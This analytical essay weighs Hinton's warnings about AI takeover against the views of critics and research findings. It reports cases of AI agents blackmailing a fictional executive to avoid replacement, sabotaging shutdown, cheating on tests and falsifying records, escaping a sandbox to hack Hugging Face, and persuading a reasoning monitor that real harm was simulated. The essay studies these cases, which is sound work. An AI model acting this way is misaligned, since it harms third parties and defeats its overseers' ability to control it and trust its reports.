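Our own history is the best evidence that intelligence brings power. Humans aren't especially strong or fast, yet they decide whether most other large animals live or die. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo bases what he calls the "second species" argument on this. People dominate the planet because of their intelligence, he argues, so if they build much more intelligent machines, those machines would be like a second species and could end up in charge. This is the same idea as Russell's gorilla problem, but Ngo says more about how intelligence leads to power.

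Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks people are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries. In her example from *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but almost all of it is other people's. If she is right, an AI cleverer than any individual would not automatically be more powerful than humanity.

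The history of exploration gives her some support. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert, where Aboriginal people lived well. They had ordinary human brains but lacked local knowledge, and they seem not to have prepared the local seeds in a way that made them safe to live on.

Grace also doubts that an AI pursuing its own goals would have much advantage over people with equally good AI tools. She notes that nobody has to cooperate with an AI they don't trust. So an untrustworthy AI would start at a disadvantage in a world where most things get done by agreement.

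Her account of human history is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it seems. An AI doesn't start out like Alice, because its training data contains much of the knowledge people have accumulated since the Stone Age. And if human power comes from sharing, it is worrying that digital copies can pool what they learn so easily. Ngo himself stresses that AIs could copy themselves and learn from one another. One of Patel's readers likewise replied to him that a single AI is already a collective.

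Patel's own evidence also supports this. Richard Trevithick, who built the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a nation's average test scores predict its prosperity much better than a person's score predicts his income. Rich countries also have better schools, so some of this correlation must come from prosperity raising scores. Still, Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through normal capitalism, without any single AI outwitting the human race. The outcome Hinton fears would then come more slowly and perhaps be harder to notice.

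Grace's point about trust is more durable. An AI can learn what we know from its training data, but training doesn't give it our property, our votes or our willingness to obey it. Until it acquired those, humans would hold most of the power despite being less intelligent.

### Can a weak model supervise a strong one?

Field reports that in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton asked how "a relatively unintelligent human" could supervise a much more intelligent system. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody can yet test the method on a superintelligence, but researchers can put a weak AI in the human's place and see how well it supervises a stronger one.

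Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with plenty of mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those faulty labels. Finally, to find out what the larger model was capable of, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure of success was

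performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and the large model gets 90% right when it learns from correct answers, which is the ceiling. If the large model gets 75% right after learning from the small one, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. If it only copied the small model, it would get 60% right and recover none of the gap.

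The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. That figure is the most worrying, because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

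A large student model can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its original training, and the supervisor's labels mainly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

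This is a little uncomfortable as a model of control, because the method works by letting the student overrule its supervisor. That is fine if they disagree only because the student knows more. If the student also had different goals, the same training would make it more confident in ignoring us. The experiment tests whether a weak supervisor can get a strong model to use its abilities when the model has no reason to resist.

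Burns and colleagues point out two other differences from the real problem. Their large model was trained on a vast amount of text by people, which already included human-level answers like the ones they wanted. Superhuman answers may be harder to draw out. A future model will also have learned human habits very well, and may imitate our mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

### What later experiments added

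Much of the later work is about when to ignore the supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) notes that training on a weak model's outputs can make the strong model worse. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports better results from a system that discards weak labels likely to do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) deals with supervisors that are less reliable because the material is unfamiliar. It gives the strong model several weak supervisors, and the model learns how much weight to give each one. The model usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was.

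*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model supervise by criticising the strong model's answers, so it doesn't have to supply or judge them. The strong model improved over successive rounds of training. This is encouraging because people can often spot a flaw in something they could never have made. For example, a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty.

The most striking result came in April 2026. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies recovered 97% of the gap after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics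 and 47% on programming.

The result didn't carry over to a large model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system and gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. But the 97% is still poor evidence about a wide gap, because it came from a narrow gap between two small models, a supervisor with about half a billion weights and a student with about four billion.

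The copies of Claude also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran them to find out. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results.

That makes the project a small example of people supervising AI that had outperformed them at their own task. They could do this because they had the correct answers and could still understand what the AI had done. Anthropic warns that this may not last, and that models could eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgement as fast becoming the weak point in oversight, because the outputs are getting longer and more complex and the judges' errors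 end up in the trained model. One response is to give the judges AI assistants. The judges would then be much like the hospital director, who can't judge an operation herself and asks another surgeon. This works well as long as the surgeons don't all make the same mistake or cover for one another.

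## Why would a smarter machine take control, and could people stop it?

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton explained why a smarter machine might seek control. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports his view that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. He said they will also want more control, because it helps them achieve those goals.

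### How a goal produces subgoals

Someone who wants to fly to Rome has to get to an airport, whether or not they like airports. Most subgoals, like this one, help only with particular goals, but a few help with almost any goal. An AI system can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money, computing power or authority. It might therefore try to stay on and gain more of these resources, even though nobody designed it to want them.

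Turner and colleagues (2021) made this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. As a simple example, suppose a system can reach any of nine outcomes if it stays on, and being switched off is the tenth. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off ranks first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the system does better by staying on.

The result is about perfect planners with goals drawn at random. Engineers don't draw goals at random, and trained networks don't plan perfectly, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems will resist being switched off. The length of the task also matters, since a program that translates a letter in two seconds gains nothing by staying on afterwards. Hinton's mechanism applies best to systems that work towards a goal for a long time, and AI companies are now trying hard to build such systems.

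### An AI told to reduce carbon dioxide

Hinton gave his clearest example in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. People produce most of the excess, so a moderately intelligent AI concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. But Hinton says a "really smart" AI would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in, and probably didn't intend to be eliminated.

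Critics such as Steven Pinker think that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough not to misread its instructions. Hinton agrees that greater intelligence would help with misreading, but he still worries because an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it. He told The Atlantic that the main concern of these systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being.

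He also worries about an AI that does care. He said a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but if it were much smarter than us, it would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Suppose the AI is trying to reduce carbon dioxide and make people happy. Governments keep delaying action, and people die with each delay, so the AI starts making their energy decisions and prevents governments from reversing them. This would be a takeover even if it killed nobody and made the air cleaner.

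The benevolent version of the example is harder to defend than the murderous one. An AI that understood what people wanted would presumably notice that they also wanted to stay in charge. To take control anyway, it would have to value the result above their right to decide, as some well-meaning officials do. The example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee obedience, but whether the AI takes control depends on what it cares about, which its intelligence doesn't determine.

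### LeCun on the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks the fear confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination", any more than horns do. They argue that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals whose dominance helped them survive and reproduce. AI has no such ancestors, so it would have the drive only if someone built it in. LeCun often points to orangutans, which are clever, mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others.

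That is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to crave power for its own sake, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on such a craving. He told Kantrowitz that an AI will "create the sub-goal of continuing to exist", and the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* explains that the AI would reach this conclusion by reasoning, without needing an instinct. The commentary adds that nobody could remove the conclusion without dismantling the AI's reasoning. That seems wrong, because a conclusion also depends on the goal it serves. A chess player who is told that the loser gets the prize will stop protecting his king, even though he reasons as well as before.

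Stuart Russell had already put the subgoal argument to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. Russell said that a robot told to fetch coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off, even if it had no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist once the coffee had arrived, and that anyone who gave a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards would be "unbelievably stupid".

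A little algebra shows where they disagree. Let *V* be the value the machine places on the work it could do if left running, and *p* the probability that people will switch it off first. Stopping them costs the machine *c* in effort, and its designers have made it dislike interfering by an amount *k*. It will interfere if

*p* × *V* > *c* + *k*

If *V* is 90, *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 5, the left side is 18, so the machine interferes unless *k* is at least 13. As LeCun says, *V* drops to zero once the coffee robot delivers the coffee. The carbon dioxide task could last a century, and *V* might be enormous. If *V* were 900, with *p* and *c* unchanged, *k* would have to be at least 175 to prevent interference.

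LeCun is right if designers can make *k* large enough and get it to cover kinds of interference nobody has thought of. In the design he proposed in 2022, a fixed part of the machine judges how bad a situation is, and learning can't alter that part. Today's chatbots have no such part, so their *k* is whatever training leaves in the weights. Hinton is right if systems push hard to complete long tasks and training leaves *k* too small or applies it to the wrong things.

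Machines could also pick up the drive LeCun describes from the text they are trained on. Chatbots didn't evolve, but they learned from an enormous amount of writing by humans, who did, and much of that writing is about people trying not to die. An AI could copy a wish to survive from it without working out that survival is useful.

Hinton partly agrees with LeCun that an AI's objectives depend on how it is designed. In the Kantrowitz interview, he speaks well of Yoshua Bengio's proposal to build AI that makes predictions and gives advice but does not act on its own. A system with no goals of its own would have no subgoals either. But companies make money from agents that get things done, so they are unlikely to build only advisers unless someone forces them to.

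### Blackmail in a simulated company

Hinton often mentions that AI has tried to blackmail people to avoid being switched off. Ma refers to AI trying to blackmail a human researcher, but in the best-known experiment the target was a fictional executive.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of an invented firm's email account. In the main version, they instructed each model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then found emails showing that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

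The researchers then varied the story to find out why. The models almost never resorted to blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with their goal. When they faced replacement by a system that would pursue the same goal, many still did, though less often. Hinton's mechanism has trouble explaining that result, because a model pursuing only its goal would have no reason to stop a replacement that shared it. The models seem more likely to have copied a wish to survive from their training data, or perhaps they were continuing a story that read like a thriller.

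The researchers had deliberately left the models very few other options, and the affair was revealed at a suspiciously convenient moment, so a model could easily have inferred that the story called for blackmail. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If it had just been acting out the story, we might expect the opposite. Still, what a model says about its beliefs is only moderate evidence of what it believes.

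Research on shutdown has had similar problems. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models, while working on simple problems, sabotaged a program that was about to shut down their computer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they stated plainly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade later reported that several models sometimes interfered even when told not to. Unclear instructions explain some of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

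These experiments show that AI models in 2025 could produce threats and sabotage without being asked to. The experiments are poor evidence of how often this would happen outside a laboratory, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A real case occurred in July 2026, though it didn't involve blackmail. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards removed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They bypassed both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

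Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they tried to fool it, and many attacked Hugging Face to look for clues. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

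Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classed 97 as seeking the scorer's code, access to it or information about it, and 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The researchers had no time to check this sorting in detail. OpenAI also says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is very close to Hinton's subgoal of gaining control. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they often sought access before they had a use for it.

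There was much less sign of self-preservation. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One that still had a large budget reasoned that a sacrifice was rational because its own chances were already close to zero. This can still be consistent with Hinton's claim that agents will want to survive, if survival is a subgoal and not an instinct. A subgoal should be easier to give up, because it should disappear once it stops being useful, and these agents thought they had already failed.

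The attack also bears on the carbon dioxide example, because it suggests that a system may understand what people meant and still do something else. Many of the agents understood that OpenAI hadn't meant them to attack another company. One noted that this was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

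OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. Nobody at OpenAI chose that objective, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that designers choose a machine's objectives. LeCun could reply that this is an argument against training chatbots by reward and for the machines he wants to build. He may be right, but companies are building chatbots trained by reward.

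Hinton goes too far when he says, as Ma reports, that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers. The agents falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the falsifications the investigators found were small trials of a technique meant to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The falsified records could still have misled a person.

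Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, finds the incident more alarming than most of these details suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that it felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that after another jump of that size, agents might keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, bring later models into it, and eventually control the company's research. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep such an operation going within six months. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information helped them do it.

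The reader's explanation fits the evidence well, but it isn't very reassuring, because Hinton's mechanism only requires an agent to try very hard to complete a task. Cotra's 50% is harder to assess. The agents were skilled and persistent, but the leading coordinator stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it didn't help with the scorer. A takeover requires agents that keep what they seize. Nothing in July showed that these agents would, though they might if they had a goal that lasted longer than a test.

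### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had searched its records and found similar cases. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test was set up wrongly and the model had access to the real internet.

Anthropic at first described that as an honest mistake, but later changed its mind, mainly because of Claude Mythos 5. This model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite a lot of evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that it might do harm and mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls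 this biased reasoning and recklessness.

Other models did somewhat better. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its targets were real, but in most replays it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company and assumed it had permission. Hints that it didn't have permission made it much less likely to proceed.

None of the models sought anything beyond the assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done or work with other agents. Anthropic's cases are therefore much stronger evidence of recklessness than of self-preservation or a wish for power. They also support Hinton's argument about subgoals less than the OpenAI case does, because the models were looking for ways to finish one exercise and weren't building up access for later use.

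The design of the tests explains only part of the models' behaviour. The models were told to hack, some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and both companies had switched off safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The test conditions explain why the models looked for a workaround, but not why they were willing to harm strangers once they found one. A faulty network setting also can't explain a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers there had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorised actions.

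Recklessness may also be easier to train away than a wish to survive. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

### Could it talk people out of switching it off?

The simplest way to stop a machine is to switch it off, and in July 2026 that worked. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later isolated the main model's weights. The show notes for One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, a podcast interview with Hinton, say that AI "can no longer be simply switched off", which wasn't true of these agents.

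The weak point in stopping the agents was noticing what they were doing. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first known message between agents dates from 12 May, more than two months before the runs were stopped. One team had seen suspicious activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't learn of its significance.

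Hinton expects a superintelligence to persuade people not to switch it off. He told 60 Minutes in 2023 that AI will be very good at convincing people because it will have learned from "all the novels that were ever written" and all the books by Machiavelli (Fortune, 2024). His favourite illustration of how someone can invade a building through persuasion alone is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the building while he stayed away.

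The comparison does show that words are enough to get people to use force. But Trump was president, and the crowd had trusted him for years. The attack also failed. Police cleared the building within hours, and Congress confirmed the election result that night. An AI would first need to win similar trust, and then overcome the kind of institutions that withstood the attack.

To measure how persuasive AI is, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people. Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards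 her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it larger. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

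These effects are large for political persuasion, but they are far from mind control. The participants had little at stake, and nobody had warned them that the AI might be dangerous. An engineer responsible for shutting down an AI would be warier. But the models in these studies are now old, and a superintelligence could have months to persuade one engineer.

A smaller experiment tested the off switch more directly. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot after spending some time with it. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark, and 13 of those 43 left it on. A person told to press the button in an emergency would probably be harder to dissuade, but this robot had only a few scripted sentences.

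### Electricity, institutions and other AIs

How many people an AI has to persuade depends on who can switch it off and who can release it. Suppose it has a 30% chance of persuading any one person, about the rate for the robot. If each of five people can switch it off alone, it has to persuade all five not to, and the probability of that is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If it only needs one of the five to release it, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. So an institution that lets many people stop an AI, and very few release it, can keep control even if quite a lot of its staff are easily persuaded.

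The calculation assumes that the five people decide independently. They may well not if they all work for a company that loses money whenever the AI is off. The AI then wouldn't need to trick anyone, because it could truthfully point out that stopping it would cost a billion dollars and let a competitor get ahead. In a few years, it might also be able to point out that stopping it would disrupt hospitals and power grids.

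Until robots can run power stations, a system that got rid of people would lose its electricity, and a clever one could predict this. This is a strong reason not to expect a sudden violent takeover by a system confined to data centres. It is a weaker reason to rule out a gradual takeover by a system that keeps people content and the electricity on. There may also be no single place to switch a system off. OpenAI expects many models from outside the company, including open ones that anyone can download, to soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents, and nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

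Other AI systems could watch for trouble much faster than people can. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the incident was a simulation. This resembles Hinton's fear that AI could get past safeguards by persuading people, although here it persuaded another machine.

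OpenAI's agents also did a poor job of policing one another. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack, and they very rarely even considered alerting a human. In one encouraging exception, an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to get access to some data, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as manipulation. Still, when Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts, it often adopted the agents' point of view.

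Hinton told the Guardian in October that people had dismissed rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He added, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin). These agents didn't take over, so OpenAI had a second chance and added safeguards. Ma reports that in late September the company disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which came after it added the safeguards.

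## Do his comparisons with babies, tigers, children and aliens hold?

Nobody has ever met a superintelligence, so Hinton uses comparisons to explain what living with one would be like. He compares AI to a tiger cub, an arriving alien, and an adult whose boss is a small child. His best hope is that it could be like a mother.

Each of these comparisons is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such an argument starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are probably alike in some further way. In 1785, for example, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and get their light from it, and some have moons. The similarities were real, but they gave him very little reason to expect inhabitants,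 because circling the sun doesn't produce life.

The number of similarities therefore matters much less than whether they produce the outcome, and whether some difference would prevent it. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a system of relations that holds in two cases, even if the things in them look nothing alike. The tiger cub comparison can therefore hold even though an AI has no teeth, if growing up changes an AI in the way it changes a tiger. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2020) agrees with his colleague John Norton that no universal formula can settle such questions, so we have to look at how the things being compared work.

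An analogy that proves nothing can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogies have suggested fruitful lines of research in many fields. Hinton's comparison with mothers is probably best judged by whether it suggests such research.

### How a baby controls its mother

Hinton knows of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. In a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario, summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that evolution has wired mothers so they can't bear the sound of their baby crying.

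Research on crying mostly supports him. Bornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, observed 684 mothers with their babies in 11 countries. When a baby cried, mothers in every country tended to pick it up and hold it, or talk to it. Brain scans of other mothers showed that the sound activated areas involved in preparing to move and speak. Crying affects other adults too. Parsons and colleagues (2012) found that adults scored higher at a game like whack-a-mole after hearing a baby cry than after hearing an adult cry or birdsong.

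Researchers know some of the chemistry behind maternal care in mice. Females that have never had pups usually ignore a lost pup's calls. When Marlin and colleagues (2015) gave some of these females the hormone oxytocin, the mice began carrying lost pups back to the nest, as mothers do.

A baby evidently doesn't need to outwit its mother to control her, so one of Hinton's qualifications is puzzling. In the Nobel interview he said that "there's not much difference in intelligence" between mother and baby, presumably to explain why the case is an exception. But a newborn can't speak or plan, so the gap in ability is enormous. That helps Hinton, because it suggests that this kind of control depends on what the more intelligent party cares about, not on the size of the gap.

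His other qualification, that evolution had to do a lot of work to give babies this control, is a bigger problem for the comparison. Baby mammals usually died if their mothers ignored them, and those mothers left fewer descendants. Over millions of years, this selected for mothers who responded. No such process selects AI models that care about people. Companies keep the models that customers like to use, and customers can like a model that doesn't care about them.

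Even evolution gave babies only limited control. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose a baby gets a benefit *B* from its mother's help, at a cost *C* to a brother or sister she might have later. The mother is equally related to both children, but the baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Natural selection therefore favours

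a mother who gives help when *B* > *C*

a baby who demands help when *B* > *C*/2

If another month of breastfeeding would reduce a future sibling's fitness by 10 units, selection favours a mother who continues only if the baby gains more than 10, and a baby who cries for the extra month if the gain is more than 5. When the gain is between 5 and 10, the two want different things, and the mother can stop breastfeeding.

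Controlling something means being able to correct or stop it as well as get it to act, and a baby also fails the first half of that test. Although the baby gets care, its mother makes nearly all the decisions. Crying can bring her running, but it can't stop her from having the baby vaccinated or moving the family to another country.

### AI mothers instead of AI assistants

In December 2024 Hinton treated the baby only as an exception to his rule, but by the following August he had turned it into a proposal. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He wanted AI systems that would still care about people after becoming smarter and more powerful than them. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*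 that he thought people should give up trying to dominate AI and take the baby's role.

Hinton thinks the usual plan of keeping AI submissive will fail because much smarter systems will find ways around any restriction (zhangxinyue (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*). In the Queen's lecture he made fun of technology executives who imagine themselves as Captain Picard of *Star Trek*, with a superintelligent assistant to carry out their orders.

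Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build an AI mother, so his proposal is a suggestion for research. He said in December 2025 that he had held this view for only a few months (Zhao, 2025), and according to the summary of the Queen's lecture he admitted that the proposal "is not very good". The analogy shows that one kind of mind can make great sacrifices to look after a much weaker one, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would do so unless somebody worked out how to make it.

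### What people would give up

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose work helped start the boom in image recognition, said at the same conference that the proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem. She said that nobody should ever be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. According to zhangxinyue, she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Her objection would stand even if the proposal worked perfectly. We accept that a baby has no say in its own life because it will grow up, and a good mother gradually makes herself unnecessary. But people might never catch up with a superintelligence, in which case they would never gain control of their own lives.

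Hinton answers, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." This doesn't answer Li, because those aren't the only two possibilities. People could also decline to build a superintelligence, or build only the advisory kind of AI that Bengio proposes. Hinton thinks AI's benefits are too great to abandon, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), though Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow its development.

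Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, suggested at Ai4 that people and AI should collaborate. That sounds more dignified than having an AI mother, but partners usually need something from each other, and it isn't clear what a superintelligence would need from us once it had its own power stations. A better model might be a grown daughter who is more capable than her frail father and looks after him, but still lets him make his own choices, such as where to live. An AI like that would answer much of Li's objection, though it would perhaps be no easier to build than an AI mother.

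### Can engineers build in an instinct?

LeCun responded to the proposal by writing that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", as quoted in TechSpot. In LeCun's version, designers hardwire a system so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails. The two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, followed by simple rules such as not running people over, according to the commentary site illuminem.

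The two men agree on less than LeCun suggests. Both want designers to build concern for people into the machine, but Hinton had just told his audience that submission wouldn't work. Submission and empathy can also conflict, since a mother who always did what her toddler wanted would let him drink bleach. A motherly AI would sometimes refuse what we asked. If an AI obeys us, we are still in charge and don't need a mother.

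Some guardrails are also much easier to build than others. An engineer can give a car sensors that detect a person in the road and a program that applies the brakes, but nobody can program empathy the same way or say which of a network's trillion weights to change to produce it. For now, companies have to train a model on examples and ratings and hope it learns to care about the right thing.

The technology writer Marie Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the whole idea sexist. She accepts that Hinton may not intend this, but says his metaphor assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Fortune also noted that he was invoking traditional femininity. This is a fair criticism of the wording, and Hinton could answer it by saying "parent" instead, since fathers look after babies too, without changing his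 argument about AI.

Boran's more damaging point comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave once its incentives change. Without the chemistry, engineers can't copy the mechanism that makes mothers reliable. They would have to invent another way to make a machine protect people reliably, which the missing chemistry doesn't rule out.

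Parental care is at least flexible. Hinton mentions in the Nobel interview that he adopted a child in Peru. Adoptive parents love children who don't share their genes, so care can extend well beyond the purpose it evolved for.

But parental care can also extend to the wrong thing. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and when the chick hatches it pushes the warblers' own eggs out. The warblers keep feeding the chick until it is several times their size. Davies and colleagues found in 1998 that a single cuckoo chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, and the warblers respond to that sound whichever bird makes it. An AI that learned from people's ratings might likewise end up caring about high ratings rather than the people who give them.

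### Mothers who harm their children

Human mothers are not perfectly reliable either, and crying sometimes provokes parents to hurt a baby instead of caring for it. Reijneveld and colleagues (2004) surveyed 3,259 parents of babies in the Netherlands. Among parents of six-month-olds, 5.6% said they had smothered, slapped or shaken their baby at least once because it was crying. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy describes how mothers with too little food or help have abandoned babies throughout history, and concludes that a mother's commitment depends a great deal on her circumstances.

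This matters more for AI than for people. When a mother harms her baby, it is a tragedy for one family, and relatives, neighbours or the police may step in. If a superintelligence harmed the people in its care, nobody might be strong enough to stop it, so a 5% chance of such a failure would be far too high.

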